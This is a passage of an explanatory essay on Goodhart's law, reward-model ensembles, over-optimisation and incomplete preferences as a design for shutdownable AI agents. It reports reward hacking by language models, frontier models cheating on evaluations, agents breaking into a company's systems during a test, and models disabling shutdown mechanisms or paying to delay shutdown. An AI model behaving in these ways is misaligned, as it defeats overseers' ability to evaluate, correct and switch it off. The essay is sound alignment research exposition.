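| √a + √b + √c | 19.0 | 15.5 | 18% |
| the smallest of a, b and c | 40 | 0 | 100% |

If true value is the sum of the three attributes' square roots, the equal split is worth √(3T) and an extreme split √(2T), so the extreme split loses about 18% at every budget. A larger budget can outweigh this loss, since an extreme split of 180 is worth as much as an equal split of 120, and an extreme split of more than 180 is worth more than the best the council could do with 120. If true value is the smallest attribute, an extreme split is worth nothing at any budget, and the loss, T/3, grows with the budget.

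Once the budget exceeds 180, the equal split gives every attribute more than 60 and so dominates all three old extremes. Maximality and E-admissibility then exclude the old extremes permanently, as property alpha requires. But both rules permit three new extremes of the same shape, each leaving one attribute with nothing.

### Which features decide the result

Giving an attribute even a small weight can prevent the worst outcome if returns diminish. If the function √a + √b became √a + √b + ½√c, where c is spending on health, the best split would give health a ninth of the budget instead of nothing. With constant returns, a small weight doesn't help. The best split for a + b + ½c still gives health nothing, because a pound spent on jobs or wildlife always adds twice as much to the score.

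Constant returns also make the permitted set larger. If the three functions are b + c, a + c and a + b, one split of the full budget can score higher than another on all three only by spending less on every attribute, which is impossible because both splits spend the same total. Maximality therefore permits every split that uses the full budget, including one that spends all 120 on jobs.

*When Goodharting is optimal* illustrates the difference with a robot that can stand in one of two squares. One candidate reward function gives reward for each turn in the left square, and the other for each turn in the right. If returns are constant and the robot considers the left function slightly more likely to be correct, its best policy is to stay on the left forever. With mildly diminishing returns, it keeps visiting both squares. The essay separately discusses how the functions interact. Some outcomes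 may serve both functions, or a gain for one may be a loss for the other, and this affects the shape of the trade-off. When the boundary of achievable outcomes is rounded, middle outcomes serve both functions fairly well. When it is flat, middle outcomes are only mixtures of the extremes, so a small error in the weights can make the agent choose an extreme.

A commenter on the essay points out that designers may find it hard to tell how quickly returns diminish. If the council maximised √a + √b + c, jobs and wildlife would get a quarter of a pound each and health would get the rest, however large the budget. An average of several functions can therefore behave like whichever function has the slowest diminishing returns. The essay recommends rescaling the functions to reduce this effect, but rescaling again requires choosing a common scale.

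A floor on each attribute limits the loss. If the law guarantees each attribute at least 20 of the 120, the extreme split becomes 20, 50, 50. The loss falls from 18% to about 2% when measured by the sum of roots, and from 100% to 50% when measured by the smallest attribute. The theorem describes what happens when floors are very low, as in the example where wildlife could fall to −5.

The most dangerous omission is one that all the functions share. Suppose the valley's heritage also matters, but none of the three functions includes it. An equal split between four attributes gives each of them 30. Taking everything from heritage gives the other three 40 each, which scores higher on every admissible function. Maximality and E-admissibility therefore forbid any spending on heritage. The usual definition doesn't count this outcome as extreme, because no admissible function gives it a low score.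 On a short menu, heritage might survive because nobody has found a way to turn it into something else, but on a longer one, a plan that destroys it dominates the plans that protect it. *When Goodharting is optimal* treats the complete absence of the ideal function as probably the most important problem to solve. The opposing claim about long menus assumes that an option that scores higher on every admissible function is actually better, which is false when the functions all leave out something that matters.

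Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell discuss two remedies. One is for the robot to keep every omitted attribute at its present level, so that any gain on a suitable proxy is a true gain. If the council starts at 40, 40, 40 and its budget rises to 150, holding jobs at 40 makes the best split for the function that omits jobs 40, 55, 55 rather than 0, 75, 75. The sum of the roots for that split is within 0.3% of the best possible. But the list of attributes the robot would have to leave alone is large and unknown.

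The other remedy is to keep changing the proxy so that it always includes the attributes on which extra resources would do the most good. The council could use the function that omits the best-funded attribute and switch functions as the funding changes, which would move the funding towards the equal split. The three incomplete functions can do well when used in turn, although each would do badly if the council followed it to the end. This works only if the robot moves slowly enough for people to react and never wastes resources. If it might waste resources, the only way to guarantee against a loss is to switch it off immediately.

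### Scores as truth plus error

When a proxy leaves out an attribute, its error depends on what the agent chooses. If true value is √a + √b + √c, where a is spending on jobs, a proxy that omits jobs equals true value minus √a, and the agent can reduce that deduction to zero by spending nothing on jobs. Other errors are accidental, as when a survey overstates the benefits of one plan. A common model of accidental errors treats an option's score as its true value plus a random error. A very high score can then mean that the option is very good or that the error is very large, and which is more likely depends on the tails of the distributions of true value and error.

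A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of large values shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. Wealth is heavy-tailed, while adult height is light-tailed because nobody is ten times taller than average. Suppose true values follow a standard normal distribution, which is light-tailed, and errors are independent of them. The table shows the average true value of the plan with the highest score. When errors are heavy-tailed, one plan in a thousand has an error above 10, and one in a million has an error above 100.

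| Errors | Highest scorer of 1,000 | Highest scorer of a million |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 | 4.9 |
| Normal, as spread out as the true values | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| Heavy-tailed | about 0.4 | about 0.04 |

With normal errors, a score of 7 most probably comes from a true value of 3.5 and an error of 3.5, because two fairly rare values together are much more likely than one extremely rare one. A longer menu therefore still leads to better plans. With heavy-tailed errors, a very high score most likely comes from a single huge error, so it gives almost no information about the plan's true value. As the menu grows, the top-scoring plan gets closer to an average plan, which may well be worse than the status quo.

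In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove two results about an agent that picks at random from the options scoring above a threshold. Both assume that errors in the score are independent of true values. If the tail of the errors falls away faster than any exponential and true values have no upper limit, the expected true value rises without limit as the threshold rises. If the errors are heavy-tailed and the true values have a sufficiently lighter tail, the expected true value returns to the average over all options. They call this second result catastrophic Goodhart, and they study it because developers train language models with learned reward functions. The reward functions they tested appeared to be light-tailed.

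Staying close to ordinary behaviour may not prevent this, because a tiny chance of an extreme plan can greatly raise the average score while barely registering as a change in behaviour. Developers often penalise a system for its KL divergence, a measure of how far its choices depart from a reference pattern. With the heavy-tailed errors above, an agent can raise its average score by about 100 by taking a 1% chance on a plan that scores 10,000, at a divergence of about 0.2. A one in 10,000 chance of a plan that scores a million gives the same increase at a divergence of about 0.003. If the scores followed a standard normal distribution, the same increase would require a divergence of at least 5,000.

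*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that drawing n answers and keeping the highest-scoring one avoids the most severe version of this problem. For a class of rewards that includes some heavy-tailed distributions but not power laws, the selected answer's score can grow no faster than a power of ln n. This limits how much drawing more answers can inflate the proxy score, but the selected answer may still be bad.

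### Weak, strong and benign Goodhart

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes forms of the law by the correlation between score and true value among the top scorers. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) uses the same names for these forms but focuses on the expected true value of the top scorers.

| Form | Correlation, in El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Expected true value, in Majka and El-Mhamdi |
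|---|---|---|
| None | stays positive | reaches its maximum while the proxy stays informative |
| Benign | not a separate form | reaches its maximum although the correlation falls to zero |
| Weak | falls to about zero | stays below its maximum |
| Strong | becomes negative | falls to its minimum |

The two papers can give the same case different names. When true values and independent errors are both normal, the correlation among the top scorers falls to zero very slowly while their true value keeps rising. The 2024 paper calls this a very weak form of Goodhart's law, and the 2025 paper calls it benign. When true values lie between 0 and 1 and the errors follow a power law, stronger selection first raises the expected true value and then brings it back to the average. The correlation becomes negative during the fall, so the 2024 paper calls this case strong Goodhart. The 2025 paper calls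 it weak because the true value ends at its average rather than its minimum.

Heavy-tailed errors are not always a problem. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if errors and true values both follow power laws and true value has the heavier tail, the correlation between score and true value among the top scorers approaches 1. In a field where a few projects are thousands of times better than the rest, a very high score may well be deserved. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) likewise summarises the results as showing that optimisation remains useful when true value has the heavier tail, but becomes useless and then harmful as the tail of the errors grows heavier by comparison.

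A proxy with a high overall correlation may still be unsafe for selecting extreme options. When errors follow a power law, El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that a proxy with a correlation of 0.9 may be safe only for choosing roughly the top half of the options, and that safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of about 0.99995. A more capable agent that chooses the best of a million plans selects far more strongly than that.

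### When errors depend on true value

Most of these results assume that errors are independent of true values. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop this assumption for jointly normal scores and find that Goodhart's law remains benign if true value varies more than the error. More generally, for such scores, a proxy that correlates positively with true value keeps leading to better options.

Other forms of dependence can ruin a light-tailed proxy. Kwa and colleagues imagine a proxy that is exact for very good and very bad options but noisy for ordinary ones, whose true values lie between −1 and 1. The noise averages zero at every true value and has twice the spread of the true values. The highest scores then almost always belong to ordinary options with large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues say that expected true value tends to 0 as the score rises. The correct limit appears to be 1, since options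 near the top of the noisy range need slightly smaller errors to reach a given score. Their main point still holds, because true value stops improving however high the score.

Heavy tails can make dependence between error and true value much more harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the errors average zero and have the same variance at every true value, but worse options have heavier-tailed errors. The most disastrous options are then the most likely to receive enormous scores, and expected true value falls without limit as selection gets stronger. This is a worst case, but it resembles the familiar worry that drastic plans may be both harmful and hard to evaluate.

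Majka and El-Mhamdi give another example, in which true value can't be negative and options with low true values tend to have larger errors. Stronger selection drives expected true value to zero, and does so faster when the errors have a lighter tail. Doubling the threshold score divides expected true value by 4 with one choice of tail and by 16 with a lighter one. So a designer can't judge how much harm to expect by looking only at the weight of the tail.

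### Independent and shared errors in a set of proxies

Suppose five admissible functions each equal true value plus an independent error. If the errors are normal, the best of a million plans on any one function has an average true value of about 3.4. E-admissibility permits up to five such plans, all of them likely to be good. The plan with the highest average score across the five functions has a higher average true value, about 4.4, because independent errors partly cancel.

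With heavy-tailed errors, the winner on each function is usually the plan with the largest error on that function. That error is typically around 100, and the plan's true value is close to average. All three rules permit these five winners, because each comes first on an admissible function. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest that combining several proxies may reduce Goodhart effects, but averaging them may not be enough. An error of 100 on one function adds 20 to the average of the five, while the best true value on the menu is about 5.

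By the same arithmetic, E-admissibility usually excludes the plan with the highest true value. That plan will usually score about 6 on each function, so it doesn't come first on any of them. It doesn't come first on a weighted average either, because at least one of the five functions must have a weight of a fifth or more, and the winner on that function gets at least about 20 from it alone. Maximality very probably permits the best plan, because a rival would have to beat it on all five functions, which have independent errors. Maximality loses this advantage if the agent can choose lotteries over plans.

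If the five functions share the same large error, they are in effect one proxy. The plan that benefits most from the error scores highest on every function, so maximality and E-admissibility permit only that plan. The agent then has to choose the wrong plan, as it did when every function omitted heritage. Under heavy tails, increasing the number of plans from 1,000 to a million would reduce the true value of the one permitted plan from about 0.4 to 0.04. Adding more functions protects good options only if the new functions have different errors.

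### Whether such models bear on extinction

Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, examine the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. They take no position on whether it is true. Instead they ask what a formal model must contain before it can help anyone evaluate a standard argument for the hypothesis, and they list five necessary conditions:

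- The designers of the model must have tried to represent reality at least somewhat accurately.
- The things people care about, such as humans and happiness, can't be basic elements of the model. A model with actions labelled "help" and "harm" fails this condition.
- The agent must be able to modify or dismantle almost anything in its environment.
- Some outcomes must represent human extinction.
- The agent must have at least one way round its restrictions: acting through other agents that respond flexibly, copying itself, tampering with restrictions that are part of its environment, or exploiting effects that its designer didn't know about.

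To prove results about a model, experts must also be able to find the best strategies in it and show that they are best. Kovarik and colleagues suspect that a model that meets the other conditions would be too complex for experts to do this.

They mention Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's work as related but don't test it against the list. It appears to fail at least two of the conditions, because its attributes are basic quantities and its robot has no restrictions to get around. The council's budget fails them too. The models of truth plus error have no environment, so they can't represent an agent that dismantles something. These models can all show how an omission or an error affects what a rule permits, but neither a proof that utility falls without limit in one of them nor a benign result is evidence about whether a real system would cause human extinction.

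## Language models optimised against several reward models

Language models offer a practical test of these ideas, because researchers can add more options and then check whether the chosen one is any good. People can't grade every answer a language model might write, so developers train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. It learns from pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one. In the usual method, the reward model gives each answer a score, and the predicted chance that people prefer one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. If one answer scores a point higher than another, the predicted chance that people prefer it is 73%.

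In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest reward-model score. The n answers are the menu, so the menu grows with n. Reinforcement learning instead changes the language model itself so that high-scoring answers become more likely, usually with a KL penalty for departing from its original behaviour. Reinforcement learning has no fixed menu, but if the penalty is weak, training can reach answers that the original model would almost never write.

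### From reward models to permitted answers

An ensemble is a group of reward models trained for the same task. If each one counts as an admissible utility function, any answer that ranks first on at least one of them is E-admissible, so all three permissive rules allow it. Experiments with a single reward model therefore show how good or bad a permitted answer can be as n grows. Experiments with ensembles mostly test other rules, which combine the members' scores into one number and maximise it. Here are three such rules, applied to three answers and two reward models.

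| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Mean | Worst score | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 9 | 1 | 5 | 1 | −3 |
| Q | 5 | 4 | 4.5 | 4 | 4.4 |
| R | 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Maximality permits all three answers, and E-admissibility with only the two models permits P and R. The mean selects P, because one very high score makes up for a low one. The worst-score rule and the variance penalty are more cautious and select Q.

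The worst-score rule never selects a dominated answer, since any answer that dominated it would have a higher worst score, but the variance penalty can. For example, if the menu also included an answer with scores of 6 and 14, the penalty would still select Q, although both models score the new answer higher.

The worst-score rule also needs a common scale. Comparisons between two answers to the same prompt don't fix the level of the scores, so one reward model may give every answer ten points more than another does. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that the minimum and median are then meaningless. They added a training term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. Maximality and E-admissibility don't need this correction.

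### The first ensemble experiments

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) studies over-optimisation, in which the score being optimised keeps rising while true quality falls. Coste and colleagues borrowed a design from Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who used a "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The gold model, with 7 billion parameters, labelled the training data for smaller reward models, most with 44 million parameters, and later graded the answers those models selected. Each ensemble had five members, which differed only in their random seeds. In some runs, Coste and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate.

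"Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization" tested best-of-n up to n = 12,500, scoring each answer by the ensemble's mean, its worst score, or its mean minus a variance penalty. With clean labels, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% over the average for individual members. With noisy labels, the improvement was up to about 75% (the abstract says 70%). Neither the worst score nor the variance penalty led to any over-optimisation, but the mean did when the labels were noisy.

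The figures for individual members are averages over all five. A permissive rule would also allow the worst member's top answer, so these averages understate how bad a permitted answer can be.

Over-optimisation was harder to control with reinforcement learning. The two cautious rules reduced it but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

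Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic. They used real human preferences and compared two kinds of ensemble. Members of a fine-tune ensemble share a pretrained network and differ only in the seed used for fine-tuning, the final training stage. Members of a pretrain ensemble also differ in the seed used for pretraining, when the network learns from a large body of general text. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models, five from each of five pretraining runs, and built each ensemble from five of these models.

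In one task, the system chose the best of 64 summaries of a Reddit post, and a larger reward model judged whether it was better than a summary from the original language model. With the largest ensemble members (3 billion parameters), the chosen summary won 85.3% of the time when selected by a single reward model, 87.3% when selected by the mean score of a fine-tune ensemble, and 90.0% when selected by the mean score of a pretrain ensemble. Selecting by the worst score in a pretrain ensemble gave 88.3%, so the more cautious rule had no advantage over averaging in this task. The single-model figure is the relevant one for permissive rules, and it is high enough that, with 64 options, the answer one reward model ranks first is usually good.

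Reinforcement learning with the smallest reward models (220 million parameters) gave much worse results. The table gives the larger evaluator's scores for the final answers in a task where the language model acts as a helpful assistant. Both ensembles average their reward models' scores.

| KL penalty | Single reward model | Fine-tune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
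| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

In every column, weakening the penalty helps at first and then does harm. The pretrain ensemble delays and reduces the decline but doesn't prevent it. With the largest reward models, the pretrain ensemble's score was still rising at a penalty of 0.01, so better proxies also delay the decline.

These scores may be too high, because the evaluator learned from the same preference data as the reward models and may share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues found more over-optimisation in reinforcement learning when they used a general language model as the judge instead.

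### Disagreement about unfamiliar answers

Reward models trained on the same comparisons learn to agree about answers like those in the data. The data do little to constrain the scores of very different answers, so those scores depend on arbitrary factors such as the random seed. Similarly, straight lines that pass close to the same small cluster of points can be far apart a long way from it. The 25 reward models in each group had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points, but they often chose different answers from a long menu.

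The next table gives the results for Reddit summaries and the largest reward models. The last two columns show the average score of a model's top answer, first on that model and then on models with different pretraining. A typical answer scores 0.67.

| n | Same top answer, different pretraining | Same top answer, same pretraining | Same top answer by chance | Own score | Score on other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
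| 2 | 78% | 86% | 50% | 1.31 | 1.16 |
| 8 | 50% | 66% | 12.5% | 2.16 | 1.81 |
| 64 | 26% | 43% | 1.6% | 2.88 | 2.35 |

With two reward models that have different pretraining, E-admissibility therefore permits an average of 1.2 answers from a menu of two and 1.7 from a menu of 64. But some of the models' disagreement comes just from having more answers to choose from. With 64 answers, they still agree about 17 times as often as chance would predict.

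The models' scores conflict less than the falling agreement suggests. At n = 64, the top answer scores 2.21 points above a typical answer on its own model and 1.68 points above on the others, which is 76% as much, the same share as at n = 2. For the other sizes and the assistant task, this share falls by between one and four percentage points from n = 2 to the largest n. If all the models' scores are normally distributed with equal spread, a correlation of 0.76 would produce a steady 76%. In the random menus, when functions agreed this well, the worst permitted option improved as the menu grew.

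This is good evidence for the opposing claim. When one reward model picks the best of 64 answers, its choice scores higher on average, both on that model and on the others, than when it picks the best of two. Having more answers to choose from tends to replace a permitted answer with one that every reward model scores higher.

Best-of-64 is a limited search, however, because the original language model wrote every answer it chooses from. Reinforcement learning searches further. Eisenstein and colleagues found that, as training continued, the reward models agreed less about how to rank the language model's new answers, especially when the KL penalty was weak. Coste and colleagues found that the variance of the scores within an ensemble almost tripled when training maximised the mean score with clean labels, and grew about 2.5 times with noisy labels. With noisy labels and a variance penalty,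 it grew only about 20%.

A wide search can therefore increase the disagreement between the admissible functions as well as add options to the menu. This fits the possibility raised earlier that the functions agree about ordinary options and conflict over radical ones, although in these experiments the functions only agreed less and did not come into conflict.

### Errors that every member shares

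Disagreement is useful as a warning, but reward models can also be wrong together. Eisenstein and colleagues identified several habits that the language models developed during reinforcement learning and that ensembles didn't prevent:

- When trained to be helpful, the assistant began to write lists. About 8% of the answers in the human data were in this format, compared with roughly half of its answers after training.
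- When trained on summary quality, the model wrote summaries twice as long and copied longer passages from the original post.
- When trained on factual accuracy, it wrote very short summaries and left out the numbers. A summary that says little contains few mistakes.

The ensembles failed here because all their reward models gave high scores to the same habits. In the comparison with straight lines, this corresponds to every line having the same wrong slope. Far from the training data, the reward models can agree closely on a score that the data doesn't support.

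Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that scores alone can't reveal an error that all the reward models share. Suppose every reward model scores lists one point too high. The scores would be the same if lists really were one point better and the models had no bias. No rule that uses only the scores, whether cautious or permissive, can tell these cases apart. Distinguishing them requires outside evidence about quality, such as a reliable check of whether an answer is correct.

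Afrin and Shihab also show how quickly shared errors reduce the value of adding models to an ensemble. If J reward models have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, their mean is as accurate as the mean of J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent models. In one of their tests, an ensemble of four was worth about 1.5 independent models, which implies a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only 1.8 independent ones. The true figures may be somewhat better, because Afrin and Shihab measured errors against another learned evaluator, and they prove that independent noise in the evaluator looks exactly like an error that all the models share.

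Their comparison of selection rules used five reward models and 32 answers to each of 120 school maths problems. The language model was very small, and only about 37% of the problems had a correct answer among the 32. Selecting by mean score gave a correct answer for 10.0% of problems, compared with 10.8% for selecting by worst score and 7.5% for using the best single reward model, so all three rules missed most of the problems that had a correct answer available. None of the five alternatives was clearly better or worse than the mean. Across all possible ensembles, five members together selected a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than one member alone, a small but real benefit.

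*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) adapts the worst-score rule to a method that trains a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Other work tries to reduce the computation that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews designs whose members share most of one network and designs that average several reward models' parameters into one model. Both may make cautious rules less effective. Eisenstein and colleagues found that sharing even the pretraining stage makes members too similar, and averaging the parameters leaves a single utility function, with no disagreement to detect.

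### What one reward model permits as n grows

Recent experiments with single reward models have produced conflicting results on how often a longer menu of answers does harm. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a language model with 3 billion parameters write up to 512 answers to each question. They scored the answers with a reward model and checked whether the chosen answer was correct. They also tested a penalty for unfamiliar answers. They trained a small network on typical answers to predict the reward model's internal features, so a large prediction error suggests that an answer is unfamiliar.

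The table gives the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

| Task | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 81.3%, then 80.3% |
| Harder maths (MATH-500) | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 13.6%, then 11.9% |
| Difficult reasoning (BigBench-Hard) | 17.3%, then 1.7% | 18.5%, then 11.0% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

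When choosing answers by the reward model alone, lengthening the menu eventually lowered accuracy on all three tasks, and nearly eliminated it on the last. If this reward model were one member of an admissible set, E-admissibility would permit every answer chosen this way. On the two harder tasks, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar answer worked best.

In one example, the reward model ranked 1,000 answers to a question about laundry and put first a long, step-by-step solution that was wrong and didn't follow the required format. The penalty moved it to 996th place. The penalty may work partly by detecting the usual format, which would help less on tasks where good answers don't look alike.

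Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, found far fewer failures. They explain when best-of-n can decline by ranking the possible answers to a prompt by score. Let Q(u) be the average true value of answers at quantile u of this ranking, so that Q(0.99) is the value of answers that score higher than 99% of the others. The expected true value of the selected answer is then

V(n) = ∫ Q(u) n u^(n−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1.

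The factor n u^(n−1) puts more weight on the top of the ranking as n grows. At n = 64, half the weight is on roughly the top 1% of answers. V can fall only if Q falls somewhere, meaning that some higher-scoring answers are worse than lower-scoring ones. If Q rises and then falls near the top, V starts to decline at a smaller n when Q's fall begins further down the ranking. A reward model can therefore rank ordinary answers very well and still fail on a long menu. Standard accuracy tests can miss this failure because they hardly measure the top 1%.

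Gui and colleagues then examined existing collections of answers, with 32 per prompt, across five tasks and many reward models. Declines were rare and occurred only in code generation. In a separate test with 256 answers to each maths problem and four reward models, accuracy never clearly fell when the reward model was given both question and answer. When the reward models were given only the answers, accuracy fell for one of them, from a peak at n = 4 to six percentage points lower at n = 256.

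This makes the results of Yu and colleagues look less typical, since both studies used GSM8K. The difference could come from the reward model, the language model or the number of answers. Most of the evidence that declines are rare comes from menus of 32 answers, while Yu and colleagues tested up to 512. Gui and colleagues warn against extending a rising curve beyond the menu sizes tested, because a fault that affects only the top thousandth of answers has little effect until the menu has around 1,000 answers.

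*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues for a limit on optimisation partly because nobody can know in advance where a proxy will fail. Gui and colleagues offer a partial answer for cases where someone has checked which answers are correct. Half of the data can then be enough to choose a maximum n, and the other half can be used to test it. This works for maths problems, but it requires a reliable measure of quality and an agent whose options resemble the ones already checked. A system that finds new kinds of options doesn't meet the second condition.

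### Whether capability brings more radical options

Drawing more answers from the same language model adds options without making the model more capable. A more capable system may also find options that a weaker one would never produce, however many times it tried. Coste and colleagues cite examples from Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), who trained agents of different capacities on flawed proxies in several simulated environments. In these examples, only the higher-capacity agents exploited the flaw. This supports the premise that more capable systems find new exploits, at least when the proxy stays the same.

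Reward models can improve too. Coste and colleagues found that larger reward models and more training data raised the final gold score, and that ensembles raised it further even when the reward models were almost as large as the language model. But in experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, the gap between a reward model's score for the answer it ranked highest and other models' scores for that answer did not disappear as the models got larger. Whether permitted options become worse therefore depends partly on whether agents improve faster than the functions used to evaluate them.

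More recently, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has reported that frontier models sometimes cheat in its evaluations by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task as intended. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation.

Nobody has shown that any of these systems, or any of the language models in the experiments above, used maximality or E-admissibility. Their behaviour is evidence that capable systems find options their designers didn't intend, but not of how an agent with a permissive rule would behave.

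Cheating would still be difficult to exclude with a permissive rule. Suppose a designer admits two utility functions, one for the test score and one for doing the task as intended. If a cheat gets full marks, no option scores higher on the test, so all three rules permit it. An honest solution with full marks only equals the cheat on that score, so it rules the cheat out only if the agent first applies Troffaes's step for ties, as with the cap on livelihoods. If the agent can pass a task only by cheating, no option on its menu would rule the cheat out.

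## AI designs that use incomplete preferences

An agent has incomplete preferences if, for some pairs of options, it neither prefers one nor counts them as equally good. This happens whenever its admissible functions rank two options differently. For different reasons, several researchers want to build AI systems with incomplete preferences, and their designs permit different extreme options.

Peter Eckersley made an early case for giving AI systems incomplete preferences in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2018). Philosophers have proved that no ranking of possible populations satisfies certain short lists of conditions that most people find compelling. Eckersley concluded from these proofs that a system making high-stakes decisions about human lives, such as a medical adviser or an autonomous weapon, should not have an objective function in the strict sense.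 It could instead use a partial ordering, which leaves some pairs unranked, or a probability distribution over complete orderings.

In a simplified example, a system can bring about one of three populations: P, a small one with excellent lives; Q, a larger one with slightly worse lives; or R, a vast one with lives barely worth living. One intuition ranks Q above P, another ranks R above Q, and a third ranks P above R. No ordering satisfies all three intuitions, but the orderings P-R-Q, Q-P-R and R-Q-P satisfy two each. If all three orderings are admissible, each population comes first in one of them, so the permissive rules allow the system to choose any of the three. It may still choose R, though it no longer has to, as it would if R-Q-P were the only admissible ordering. Eckersley offered only conjectures about how uncertain objectives relate to severe unintended consequences.

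In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) defend incomplete preferences more broadly. They argue that people hold values with no common scale, that a rational agent need not maximise expected utility, and that expected utility theory doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable. They list several ways to represent incompleteness, including utilities that are vectors (several scores per option) and utilities that are intervals. This choice affects whether extreme options are allowed, because vectors let the agent use maximality, whereas intervals allow only interval dominance, which kept the untreated mine on the valley's final menu. For safety, they also favour tool-like systems with a limited scope, which shortens the menu, and standards for each system's social role that the people affected have agreed on.

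### Preferences only between runs of equal length

The shutdown problem is to design a useful agent that doesn't resist being switched off. Benavoli and colleagues cite tests in which language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Thornley proved in 2024 that many agents have a reason to do this. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) explains that the result applies to agents that have transitive preferences, plan backwards from their last decision and meet several other conditions. Such an agent acts on its preference between what would follow if someone pressed the shutdown button and what would follow if nobody did. It will prevent the shutdown if it expects to achieve more by staying on, and cause it if it expects to achieve more by being off.

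In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) point out that such theorems all assume complete preferences. Thornley's proposal drops that assumption. A trajectory is everything the agent does until someone shuts it down. The agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. Lacking a preference here means choosing at random, so the agent picks a length at random and then takes the best trajectory of that length.

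A set of admissible functions can produce the same preferences. The functions all rank trajectories of equal length identically, but each function adds its own bonus, of any size, to each length. One trajectory can then dominate another only if they are equally long, and a trajectory can rank first under some function only if it is the best of its length. Maximality and E-admissibility therefore permit the best trajectory of each length and no others, except in ties. Interval dominance permits every trajectory, because the bonuses can raise any trajectory's highest score above any other's lowest score.

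An agent rarely knows how long it will run. Thornley derives a rule called Neutrality+ for this case, and Cullen and colleagues restate it. The rule applies when the options share the same finite set of possible run lengths. The agent works out each option's expected score at each length, adds up those scores without weighting them by how likely each length is, and chooses the option with the highest total. The table gives an example with one short and one long run.

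| Option | Score if the run is short | Score if it is long | Chance of a long run | Expected score | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the overseer alone | 10 | 40 | 50% | 25 | 50 |
| Persuade the overseer to delay shutdown | 9 | 39 | 90% | 36 | 48 |
| Break into another firm's computers | 30 | 200 | 99% | 198.3 | 230 |

If only the first two options are available, an ordinary maximiser will persuade the overseer, but a neutral agent will leave the overseer alone. Persuasion would lose the neutral agent one point at each length, and it gives no weight to the greater chance of a long run.

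### Training agents to be neutral

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced a reward function for training such agents. An agent moves around a small grid collecting coins and can press a button that delays its shutdown. It plays the same grid many times without remembering its earlier runs. On the ith run, a coin of value c earns

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

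where k is the number of available lengths, a is the number of earlier runs with the same length as this one, m is the most the agent could collect in a run of this length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Dividing by m removes the advantage of long runs, in which there are more coins to collect. The first factor discourages repetition. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent has chosen the long one four times in a row. On the fifth run, the factor is 0.81 for another long run and about 1.23 for a short one. The agent can't simply alternate, because it doesn't remember what it chose. Thornley and colleagues prove that the best policy is to choose each length with equal probability and then collect as much as possible.

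They first trained simple agents on a single grid. Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks on many grids and tested them on new ones. Depending on the algorithm, these agents were 11% or 18% more useful than agents rewarded only for coins. Usefulness here means the coins an agent collected as a share of the most it could have collected at its chosen length. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random reduced overfitting.

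A later version of *Towards shutdownable agents*, posted on the forum LessWrong, adds results for two small language models. Training used 2,048 multiple-choice prompts, each offering a good and a bad option at each of two lengths. One test used new tasks of the same kind. In another, with 500 prompts, the model could make a longer run more likely by accepting a lower score at each length, as in the second row of the table above. Doing so raised its expected score.

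| Measure | Qwen3-8B, before and after training | Llama-3.1-8B, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of choosing the long run | 99.5%, then 48.7% | 78.9%, then 50.2% |
| Average probability of paying to influence shutdown | 62%, then 30% | 42%, then 23% |
| Prompts on which influencing shutdown was the likeliest answer | 59%, then 0.6% | 53%, then 0% |

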